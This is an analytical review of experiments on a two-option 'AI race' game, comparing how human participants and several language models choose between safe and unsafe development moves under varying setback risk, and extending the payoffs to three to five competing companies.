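Fernández Domingos and Han did not originally plan the 0.1 condition. They added it to test a prediction from their revised model, which allowed for participants who opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. The revised model predicted clearer differences at lower risk. They ran the 0.6 condition in June and July 2024, the 0.9 condition between August and October, and the 0.1 condition from November 2024 to July 2025. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to a risk level, and the nationality row shows how much the three groups differed.

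### A weak response to the size of the risk

The registered comparison between p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 showed no difference in Unsafe play. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 percentage points less Unsafe play at p = 0.9 to about 7 points more. That range allows for a modest response to risk, but not for a drop as large as the strong-selection model predicts.

Participants played Unsafe about 8 points more often at p = 0.1 than at the two higher risks, 0.6 and 0.9. In a figure caption, Fernández Domingos and Han write that Unsafe play was significantly higher at the higher risks. This is almost certainly a slip, because their table of averages and discussion of the results both contradict it.

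The 8-point difference is statistically significant in the researchers' tests, though only narrowly in the sample used for the main analysis. Those tests treat every participant as an independent observation, but two people who race each other influence each other's choices. When the researchers group the data by pair and control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant. Because of the order in which they ran the conditions, the difference is weak evidence that people respond to risk at all. It is also small compared with the variation among individuals, whose rates of Unsafe play had a standard deviation of about 24 points.

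At p = 0.9, the highest risk, participants played Unsafe more than half the time, compared with 1.9 per cent in the model. Conditionally Safe (CS) does so well in the model partly because most other companies there play it too. Suppose a participant instead meets a rival who plays Unsafe at random in 56.4 per cent of rounds, the human average. A Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS) player never finishes behind this rival, and a CS player never finishes ahead. At p = 0.9, the expected totals are about 7 units for Always Safe, 12 for Always Unsafe, 23 for CS and 38 for CAS. These figures are only a rough guide because real rivals did not choose at random, but someone who expected an average opponent still had a decent reason to open with Unsafe.

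Participants' attitude to risk did not predict how often they played Unsafe. Pham and colleagues, who reanalysed the same data, found a correlation of −0.015 between how risky a gamble a participant chose and their rate of Unsafe play. The average rate was between 49 and 62 per cent for every choice of gamble.

Risk attitudes may still matter in a race. One choice among six small gambles is a crude measure of them. More importantly, a high rate of Unsafe play doesn't always mean high risk. A participant who deliberately stays behind an Always Unsafe rival plays Unsafe in all rounds but one, yet faces no setback. A very cautious person and a very bold one could therefore have nearly the same rate. Pham and colleagues found that the choice of gamble differed among groups of people with different sequences of moves, which fits this possibility.

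### Responding to the rival

The best predictor of a participant's next move was what the rival had just done. Fernández Domingos and Han used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice. In their full model, the rival's previous Unsafe choice has a coefficient of 0.607, with a significance level of 0.002. (The significance level is the probability of finding a coefficient at least this far from zero if there were no real association. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.)

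For a participant who was about level with the rival and had played Safe in the previous round, a coefficient of 0.607 means that the odds of playing Unsafe were e<sup>0.607</sup>, or 1.83, times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. If the chance of playing Unsafe was 50 per cent after a Safe choice by the rival, it would be 65 per cent after an Unsafe one. For a participant who had just played Unsafe, an interaction term raises the coefficient to about 1.01, and the chance would rise from 50 to 73 per cent.

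The registered analysis gives a weaker result, using a regression that allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. The coefficient on the rival's previous choice is 0.282 (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor is the participant's own previous choice, at −0.620, so participants who had just played Unsafe were less likely to play it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe this as matching their main regression, but in that regression a participant's own previous choice has no significant effect.

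Neither regression is clearly the right one. The software paired players at random, so two players who both often play Unsafe may have led each other to do so. A regression that controls for the pair's general level of Unsafe play can therefore remove some of the mutual influence it is supposed to measure. The main regression can instead overstate the effect of the rival's latest move by including similarity that built up over several earlier rounds.

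Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their coefficients are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened before it. Suppose player A's Unsafe move in round three provokes player B to play Unsafe in round four, and A plays Unsafe again in round five. A may be responding to B or continuing as before. An experimenter could distinguish the two by having participants race against a computer that plays Unsafe in random rounds.

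Most of the variation in players' choices remains unexplained. The full model has a pseudo-R², a measure of fit, of 0.040, where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as excellent. The model with only the risk level, demographics and attitude to risk has a pseudo-R² of 0.006, so the history of the race does add information. When Pham and colleagues trained a different kind of statistical model on the human decisions, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight and the gap in progress for 14 per cent. Its balanced accuracy in classifying choices as Safe or Unsafe was only 54 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

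### Does falling behind drive Unsafe play?

The paper's title attributes Unsafe play to falling behind, but this claim has less support than the claim about the rival's last move. If it were right, participants with larger leads would play Unsafe less often, and the coefficient on the lead would be negative. In the two models without interaction terms, the coefficient is positive (0.106 and 0.065) but not significant at the usual level, so participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely on average to play Unsafe.

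The coefficient on the lead is negative only when the effect of the lead can vary with what both players did in the previous round. The published value of −0.296 applies only when both had played Safe. Adding the interaction terms gives the slopes for the other three combinations of previous choices. The last column shows what each slope would mean for a participant who is one step behind and would have a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe if level.

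| Previous round | Calculation | Slope per step of lead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −0.30 | 57% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −0.296 + 0.218 | −0.08 | 52% |
| Only the participant Unsafe | −0.296 + 0.466 | +0.17 | 46% |
| Both Unsafe | −0.296 + 0.466 + 0.218 − 0.183 | +0.21 | 45% |

Participants who were trailing played Unsafe more often after a round in which both players chose Safe. Trailing made little difference after the rival alone played Unsafe, and it went with less Unsafe play in the remaining cases. Participants played Unsafe in more than half of their rounds, so both players can't usually have chosen Safe. The evidence for the increase after two Safe moves is also weak. Its p-value is 0.048, which rises to 0.113 if the model leaves out the participant's first move. The analysis was also exploratory and used several versions of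 the model, so a result this close to the threshold deserves little confidence.

The regression may also understate a real tendency to speed up when behind. Playing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so people who like playing it will often be in the lead. Pham and colleagues warn about the same problem in races between language models. They also report that human winners played Unsafe 16 points more often than losers, but this direction follows from the rules, because both players complete the same number of rounds and whoever has more Unsafe rounds wins. Controlling for the first move removes some of the influence of a player's preference for Unsafe, and the slope after two Safe moves becomes more negative when the model includes it, from −0.238 to −0.296.

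Falling behind is also hard to separate from copying. At the start of round two, a participant is behind only if the rival alone played Unsafe in round one, so any urge to catch up then will look like a response to the rival's move. The data reasonably support the title if "falling behind" just means that a rival pulled away in the previous round. There is little sign in them that a deficit built up over earlier rounds has a separate effect.

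If people play Unsafe more when they are behind, Fernández Domingos and Han would attribute this to a fear of falling behind. Another possible reason is that losers are exempt from the setback, so playing Unsafe is least risky for a company that expects to lose.

If a race happens to end after round nine and one company is a full step behind before that round, it can't catch up in time, so an Unsafe move earns it 1.4 extra units at no risk. The leader would also earn 1.4 extra units from an Unsafe move, but it has about 112 units at stake and would add p/9 to its setback risk. Its expected loss from the added risk is about 1.2 units when p is 0.1, 7.5 when p is 0.6 and 11.2 when p is 0.9. At the two higher risks, only the leader has a good reason to slow down, even if neither company is risk-averse.

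The two explanations lead to different predictions. Fear of losing should matter most when a company is only half a step behind, because that is when it has the best chance of catching up. A company further behind can count more on being exempt from the setback, because it is more likely to lose. The exemption should also matter much less at p = 0.1. Fernández Domingos and Han observe that leaders have less incentive to take risks especially when p is high, which fits the second explanation, but their regressions don't test whether the effect of the lead changes with p. A version of the race in which losers also face the setback would be a better test. Participants explained their reasoning in a survey afterward, but the data prepared for release exclude those written answers.

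### Position and risk in other contests

Some evidence that laggards take more risks comes from sport. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and World and European Championships. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, and a heavier one is a bigger gamble, so the announcement measures risk separately from performance. Announced weights rose by 1.8 kilograms from first place to sixth, about half the usual increase between attempts. They declined after sixth place, and lifters ranked about eighteenth or lower took no more risk than the leader.

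Genakos and Pagliero suggest that lifters far down the ranking have little chance of catching up. If people in the AI race likewise took more risk when narrowly behind and less when far behind, a regression with a single straight slope would not separate the two responses. The lifters' motives are somewhat ambiguous too, however. Most of the rewards go to the medallists, so a lifter in sixth place also has less to lose from a failed attempt.

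Other tournaments don't show the pattern. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no support, in a natural experiment with professional teams, for the idea suggested by theory that the team behind would gamble in the final stage because it had nothing to lose.

Whether a leader takes risks may depend on how it can defend its lead. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) found that risk-taking in a two-person laboratory tournament depends on the size of the lead and on whether the players' risky choices tend to succeed or fail together. When they do, a leader can protect its position by taking the same gamble as the laggard. Speed in the AI race works this way because an Unsafe move always brings 1.5 steps. A leader who matches a rival's Unsafe moves is sure to stay ahead, which could explain why being ahead was associated with more Unsafe play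 after both players had played Unsafe.

In patent-race experiments, people who fall behind often invest less. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 participants compete in 470 races to accumulate 16 points of knowledge. In each round a player could invest nothing (0), a little (1) or a lot (2). In the longer races, average investment was 1.65 when the players were level, 1.47 for the player ahead and 0.84 for the player behind. Participants who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. The differences in investment between positions mostly grew in the second half of the sessions, which suggests that people learned to give up hopeless races.

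An earlier patent-race experiment found less difference between leaders and followers. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers, provided the followers were not far behind, and found only limited support for the theory he tested. In both experiments, a discouraged player could save money by slowing down, which a trailing company in the AI race cannot. What people do when they are behind seems to depend heavily on what speed costs them, so a general fear of falling behind is a less convincing explanation.

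### Fitting the evolutionary model

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that their evolutionary model reproduces the pattern across the three risk levels. This holds only at the best-fitting settings, with weak selection and frequent mutation. With strong selection, the predictions are far from what people did:

| Maximum risk p | Predicted Unsafe play, strong selection | Observed |
|---|---|---|
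| 0.1 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.6 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The strong-selection model also predicts the drop in the wrong place. It predicts almost no change between 0.1 and 0.6, where people's behaviour changed a little, and a very large change between 0.6 and 0.9, where their behaviour didn't change.

Weakening selection improves the fit because it moves every prediction toward 50 per cent Unsafe play, which is close to the human rates. This effect has little to do with the race. With no selection, the model predicts exactly 50 per cent Unsafe play at every level of risk, because the population drifts among the four strategies without favouring any of them. Swapping the labels Safe and Unsafe turns Always Safe into Always Unsafe and CS into CAS, so such a population plays both actions equally often. Fernández Domingos and Han also fixed the higher mutation rate before fitting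 the model, and they had only three medians to match, one for each condition.

Assuming that people dislike risk doesn't fix the strong-selection version. As the square-root example showed, this assumption can remove the predicted difference between the 0.6 and 0.9 conditions, but only by predicting that people play Safe almost all the time in both.

The model relies on imitation between races, but each participant in the experiment played only one race and could not copy a strategy that had earned more in another. A model of imperfect individual decisions might describe their behaviour better. Kassab and Xie describe a patent-race experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) in which people responded less to the rules than exact equilibrium predicts. A theory in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes matched those results well. Such a theory could also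 explain a weak response to the setback risk without assuming evolution.

Before anyone had played the 0.1 condition, the revised model predicted clearer differences at lower risk. The difference that appeared was in the expected direction, which counts in the model's favour.

### Competition never varied

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure and not focus only on individual risk. But every participant in their experiment faced one rival, the same prize and the same speeds, and only p changed. Nobody played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to having one. An Unsafe move earns 1.4 units more whatever the rival does, and some people may have chosen it for that reason alone.

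They list this among the limits of their study. A condition with a shared prize would address it directly, because the calculations for such a prize predict much less racing at p = 0.6.

An innovation experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), which Kassab and Xie also review, did vary competition. More competition led firms that were level with their rivals to invest more and firms that were behind to invest less. The effect of easing competitive pressure might therefore depend on how close the companies are.

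Fernández Domingos and Han also propose testing commitments and coordinated slowdowns. In Kassab and Xie's account, Silipo (2005) let players in a patent race choose whether to invest cooperatively. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finishing line. Players in the AI race can't see a finishing line, so an agreement between them might last longer. No experiment has yet given them the chance to make one.

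## How language models play the race

Pham and colleagues had seven large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same two-player game as the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, and compared the models' choices with the human records. If models play as people do, they could replace some costly experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han needed more than a year to collect 173 races between people, while a model can play as many as a researcher can pay for. How models play also matters in itself, because companies may one day let AI agents make decisions like those in the game.

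### Copies racing copies

In each race, two copies of the same model played against each other. A prompt gave each copy the round number, the maximum risk p, the state of the race and both companies' previous moves. Each copy had to answer Safe or Unsafe before learning the other's choice. A separate program tracked progress, payoffs and setbacks, so a model's arithmetic errors could affect its choices but not the scoring.

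The comparison uses the first five rounds, which every race includes. It covers 340 human records and 60 records for each model, two from each race.

| Player | Unsafe play in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models (Google) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes within two points of the human average, but groups that play very differently can have the same average. If one player always plays Unsafe and another never does, their average is 50 per cent, the same as for two players who alternate.

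To compare whole patterns of play, Pham and colleagues described each record by the player's moves, the rival's moves and the gap in progress in each of the five rounds. A clustering program then grouped similar records without using predefined strategies. It found eleven clusters and left 13 per cent of the records unassigned. Human records appeared in all eleven. Three mostly Safe clusters held 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records, and two clusters held all of Claude Opus 5's and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4-nano, the model closest to the human average, had the largest share of unassigned records, at 52 per cent.

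The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict which language model had produced a record, or whether a human had. It correctly classified 97 per cent of the records from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but only 33 per cent of those from humans, because different people played like different models.

The title *Humans Are More Diverse* describes these results correctly, but the experiment's design makes some of the difference inevitable. The human records come from 340 people, while a model's 60 records come from one system that received nearly the same prompt each time. One person who played 60 races might be repetitive too. Each model also raced against a copy of itself, which further narrows the range of patterns. If both copies always choose alike, neither gets ahead, so no pattern that involves a lead can occur. Races between different models would give a fairer comparison.

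Evidence from another game also suggests that people are harder to classify. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people and AI systems exchanged messages in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The AI announced tit-for-tat in about half the cases, while fewer than 4 per cent of the people did. Most people stated no identifiable strategy, though they may have followed one without saying so.

### Responses to the stated risk

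People played Unsafe about 8 points more often at p = 0.1 than at the higher risks. The models' responses ranged from almost nothing to a complete reversal. These are the rates over whole races for the five models that Pham and colleagues tabulate:

| Model | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
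| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Each figure comes from only ten races, so differences of a few points mean little, but the decline in the Gemini models is large enough to take seriously. None of the five shows the collapse between 0.6 and 0.9 that the evolutionary model predicts under strong selection.

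Claude Opus 5 is missing from the table, but the paper's text describes its play. It chose Unsafe in almost every decision at p = 0.1 and in almost none at p = 0.9. If its races were divided equally among the three risk levels, its average Unsafe rate of 33 per cent implies that it also played Safe at p = 0.6. The paper also states that all of Claude Opus 5's records fall in clusters that open with both companies playing Safe. That is hard to reconcile with its Unsafe play at p = 0.1 and may be a mistake.

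By the totals calculated earlier, this policy is better at all three risk levels for two companies that are certain to act alike. But the model may not have worked out the totals, since a crude rule, such as playing Unsafe whenever the stated risk looks small, would produce the same choices. Races at p = 0.2 or 0.3 would help distinguish the two explanations, because mutual safety becomes the better policy above p = 0.132.

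Opus 5's near-total dependence on the stated risk also makes it falsely appear to reciprocate its rival's moves. When Pham and colleagues fitted to Opus 5 the kind of statistical model they had used for people, the rival's previous move received 43 per cent of the predictive weight, close to the human figure of 48 per cent. But the rival was a copy of Opus 5 given the same value of p. Both copies kept playing Unsafe at p = 0.1 and Safe at p = 0.9, so the rival's last move always matched Opus 5's next one. Because the stated risk explains both moves, the statistical model could not separate its effect from that of the rival's move. Pham and colleagues point out this artefact themselves.

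*Safe or fast* does treat Claude Sonnet 5 as a match for people, with 51 per cent of the weight on the rival's last move. Some of the same doubt applies, because Sonnet 5's records also fall almost entirely in two clusters and the statistical model predicts its moves with a balanced accuracy of 92 per cent. The rival's behaviour may therefore have varied too little to isolate its effect.

Racing a model against a copy of itself hides the differences between strategies that matter most in the theory. Researchers can tell whether a model copies its rival or always plays the same action only if the rival plays a different action.

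In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models played against 13 fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. This is good evidence of reciprocity, though in a different game from the race.

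### What the comprehension audit tested

A model can return a valid move without having followed the game, so Pham and colleagues asked one model questions about the rules and the state of a race, and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37.0% |
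| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could state the rules but often failed to apply them. Across the audit, its accuracy was 76 per cent when the question included a verified calculation and 52 per cent when it did not.

The audit tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with about 7 billion parameters. Qwen isn't one of the seven models compared with people, so its errors don't show whether Claude, Gemini or the GPT models understood the race. The human participants didn't answer the audit's questions either. They passed a different comprehension test, and many of them would probably have struggled to calculate an expected payoff.

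Poor arithmetic doesn't rule out sensible play, because a Conditionally Safe player needs to know only its rival's last move. But Qwen's arithmetic scores are too low to treat its choices as the result of a reliable calculation.

Qwen's behaviour in simpler games gives another reason for caution. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), Qwen 2.5 7B played four repeated games against copies of itself. It changed its action between rounds 94 per cent of the time, and kept alternating even in games where one action was always better. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* describes a similar two-round cycle. A model that alternated like this in the AI race would play Unsafe half the time, not far from the human average, regardless of risk.

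The habit can vary. Qwen's rate of switching fell by 83 points when Lorè and colleagues let the agents exchange a non-binding sentence before each move. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated almost all the time.

### Changing the prompt but not the game

Pham and colleagues varied the prompt without changing the game's rules. In one test on Qwen, they added a card listing the immediate payoff, progress and added risk for each combination of moves. Unsafe play rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent, although the confidence intervals overlap, and the average payoff hardly changed. Only 3 per cent of first-round choices differed, so most of the divergence built up later, as each changed move altered the information given to the model in the next round.

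The card may have pushed the model toward Unsafe. Its payoff and progress figures favour Unsafe in every comparison, and it leaves out how long the race will last. Although the figures are correct for a single round, relying on them can lead to a worse decision about the whole race.

In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the game through eight different stories. When P stood for Safe, six of the stories changed Qwen's play by as much as 34 points relative to an abstract version. None did when Q stood for Safe, even though the game was identical. The researchers alternated the two codes between repetitions and did not test both under fully matched conditions, so the letters may not be the whole cause. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, scoring 12.5 per cent on updating the state. The result therefore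 shows that Qwen's output was unstable, but not how a player who understood the game would react to the letters.

The largest effects came from a sentence about the company's executive. It described one of six attitudes to risk, adapted from the kind of gamble that the human participants had chosen before their race. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 points across seven models, five from the main comparison and two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. For some of them, the sentence mattered far more than the actual risk:

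| Model | Change in Unsafe play when p rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | Change from most cautious to boldest description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | +2 points | +50.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −1 point | +98.2 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −46 points | +62.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | about −100 points | +81.6 points |

The figures for risk and for the descriptions come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. People's choice of gamble had almost no relation to Unsafe play. But the researchers measured a preference that people already had, while the models received an instruction. A model that takes more risks when its prompt describes a bold executive is following the prompt, so its play doesn't show what preference, if any, it has without that instruction.

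In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini agents reached the Nash equilibrium in market games when prompted to consider only the current round. They cooperated when the prompt included an explanation of how lower bids would benefit everyone and advice to match cooperative rivals and punish the others. The agents could carry out a cooperative strategy, but most of that strategy came from the prompt.

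### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races in which three, four or five copies of one OpenAI model competed. The table gives Unsafe play across the three risk levels:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 83.7% | 16.2% |
| Four | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| Five | 84.0% | 21.9% |

Neither model chooses Unsafe steadily more often as the number of competitors grows. GPT-5.4-nano's Unsafe rates are about 30 points higher in the multiplayer races than in the two-player races, but the third company may not be the cause, because the multiplayer runs had no matching two-player condition and the data came from mixed sources.

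Even among the multiplayer races, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because adding a company also changes the payoffs in each round and lengthens the prompt, and a model may react to either. With ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, chance can easily produce differences of several points.

The researchers also used these races to re-examine whether falling behind leads to Unsafe play. Without any description of an executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20 per cent of its decisions when leading or tied for the lead and in 33 per cent when last. With the two boldest descriptions, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues attribute this reversal to the fact that frequent Unsafe play itself puts a company in the lead, a problem that also arose in the human data.

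The original pattern may also be flawed, because tied companies count as leaders. All companies are tied in round one and stay tied until they make different moves. For a model that usually plays Safe, the leaders therefore include every company in the races where all of them keep playing Safe, which lowers the leaders' rate whether or not falling behind has any effect. GPT-5.4-nano's rates hardly depended on its position.

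Adding agents can make conflict more common even if none becomes more aggressive, because there are more agents that could attack. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), copies of four models chose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and a single attack ended the game. Conflict broke out in 65 per cent of games between two agents and 81 per cent of games among three. If two agents acting independently produce conflict 65 per cent of the time, each holds back with probability √0.35, or 0.59. Three such agents would produce conflict in 1 − 0.59³, or 79 per cent, of games. Copies tend to act alike, which would make this effect smaller, but the raw increase still overstates how much a third agent changes the behaviour of the others.

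### Other repeated games

Safe play in the race does not always reflect a general tendency to cooperate. Affonso found that GPT-5 Nano, the safest model in the race, cooperated least of 25 models in the prisoner's dilemma, at 1.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, which played Unsafe in 73 per cent of the first five rounds of the race, cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that game. The Claude models are more consistent. Earlier versions of Sonnet and Opus cooperated in about 70 per cent of rounds, and their successors play relatively safe in the race.

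The names of the options may explain part of the reversal. Affonso labelled them with neutral letters, whereas in the race they were called Safe and Unsafe, and a model trained to avoid harmful answers might favour anything named Safe. The games also differ in their payoffs, and the players in Affonso's games knew the number of rounds. Running the race with neutral labels on GPT-5-nano would be a cheap way to test whether the names matter.

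Rankings by company also vary between studies. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found an OpenAI model the most cooperative of four and a Google model the most aggressive. He cites an earlier tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, with random endings, that found the same contrast. But in Affonso's results, the newest Google models cooperate far more than OpenAI's small ones.

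Zúñiga Bolívar also used a different method, asking models to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude and then simulating a population in which successful attitudes spread. Cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This shows which of the requested attitudes succeeded, but it doesn't show how a model would play without being assigned one.

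Models seem to respond to information about when a game ends. All of Chupilkin's games lasted at most ten rounds, but only some of the agents knew this. Conflict occurred in 65 per cent of games when the agents did not know the limit and in every game when they did. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. Hiding the end of the game may therefore restrain some models and make little difference to others.

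Letting Chupilkin's agents write to each other also reduced conflict, from 65 to 42.5 per cent, even though their promises were not binding. Pham and colleagues did not let their agents exchange messages.

The ability to coordinate may matter when different models meet. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. Two copies of a model can coordinate simply by being alike when they choose between Always Safe and Always Unsafe at p = 0.6, where the choice depends on trust in the rival. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, so cooperation among copies in a repeated game may not carry over to brief encounters.

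### What model play can tell us about companies and agents

Researchers disagree about whether language models can stand in for people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can reproduce human results in game experiments. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* concludes that models are far from reproducing human behaviour and that more optimistic findings don't generalise.

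The second view has more support for this race. The models' average rates of Unsafe play differ by up to 66 points, while raising the setback risk changed human play by about 8 points at most. A researcher who used GPT-5-nano as a stand-in would conclude that companies are cautious, and one who used a Gemini model would conclude the opposite. Human participants are an imperfect substitute for companies, which have boards, investors and staff who disagree, and replacing the participants with a model adds more uncertainty. Models are still useful for finding confusing instructions or testing a new condition, such as a shared prize, before anyone pays people to play it.

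The results are more directly relevant to AI agents, because the model itself makes the decisions. They suggest that a company's instructions could matter more than its choice of model, since one sentence about an executive moved some models from almost always playing Safe to almost always playing Unsafe. However, a low rate of Unsafe play in the game doesn't show that a model would be careful with real safety work.

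If competing companies let the same model make such decisions, their race might resemble these experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 would probably both stay Safe at p = 0.6. But a company can't be sure its rival will use the same model, and it can't learn from races between copies whether its own model would keep playing Safe against an Always Unsafe rival or switch to Unsafe after the first round.

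## More competitors, and harm that falls on everyone

A company has more to gain from abandoning mutual Safe play when it has more rivals. Its share of the prize rises from half to the whole with one rival, and from a fifth to the whole with four. In the two-company game, a setback harms only the company that suffers it, while the disasters people fear from AI would harm rivals and bystanders too.

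### Three, four or five companies

Pham and colleagues extended the game to N companies with a payoff rule from the older finish-line race. The companies still share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. If k of them play Safe, the speeds add up to k + 1.5(N − k), and

- each Safe company earns 4 ÷ [k + 1.5(N − k)] − 1,
- each Unsafe company earns 1.5 × 4 ÷ [k + 1.5(N − k)].

Companies tied for first split the prize of 100 equally, and the setback rule stays the same. The round payoffs shrink as companies join:

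| Round payoff to a company | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All play Safe | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.2 |
| It alone plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| It alone plays Safe | 0.6 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| All play Unsafe | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.8 |

As before, the thresholds for the maximum risk p come from the nine-round totals for Always Safe and Always Unsafe. With five companies, each expects 20 − 1.8 = 18.2 if all play Safe and 27.2(1 − p) if all play Unsafe. A company that plays Unsafe while the other four play Safe expects 109.8(1 − p). All five therefore do better if all play Safe than if all play Unsafe when p is above 9/27.2 = 0.33, and Safe is the best reply to four Safe rivals when p is above 91.6/109.8 = 0.83.

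| Companies | All better off Safe above | Safe is best reply to all Safe above | Unsafe is best reply to all Unsafe below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.78 | always |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | always |

These figures mix two effects, because each new company brings another rival for the prize and also takes a slice of a fixed market. Four Safe companies only just cover their safety costs, and five lose money every round and stay in only for the prize. One can separate the effects by letting the market grow to 2N, so that a round pays 1 when all are Safe and 2 when all are Unsafe, however many companies there are:

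| Companies | All better off Safe above | Safe is best reply to all Safe above | Unsafe is best reply to all Unsafe below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

About four-fifths of the rise in the middle column remains, so most of it comes from rivalry for the prize. With a very large prize, that threshold is 1 − 1/N. In the last column, once three or more companies race in the fixed market, no risk short of certainty makes Safe the best reply, but in the growing market a high enough risk still does. The language-model races with three to five players used the fixed market, so they also mix the two effects.

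Han and colleagues ran into the same problem. In a long race without detection, they show, mutual safety can be better for everyone only if the market is worth more than N times the safety cost, and they raised it from 4 to 6 for their simulations of the long race with five teams. In a short race with a large prize, they find that the number of teams changes only the upper border of the dilemma zone, where all would be better off Safe but imitation leads to Unsafe play. That border is 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where s is the Unsafe speed and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Here it is beside the same zone for the hidden-horizon game, with the market fixed at 4:

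| Companies | Dilemma zone, finish-line race | Dilemma zone, hidden horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.13 to 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.33 to 0.88 | 0.20 to 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.33 to 0.92 | 0.26 to 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 0.94 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

Han and colleagues' explanation applies to both games. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe company, and one is enough to take the prize from all the Safe ones.

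Adding a third company also makes a late switch to Unsafe more tempting. With two companies at p = 1, switching in round five of a Safe race is worth slightly less than staying Safe. With three, switching is worth at least 56 units, compared with 36 for staying Safe.

### Does an extra competitor make a catastrophe more likely?

In the models covered so far, more competitors have meant more racing. When a disaster hits everyone, the effect of more competitors differs between models, depending on where the danger comes from and what a company stands to lose.

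In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each team a capability and let it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

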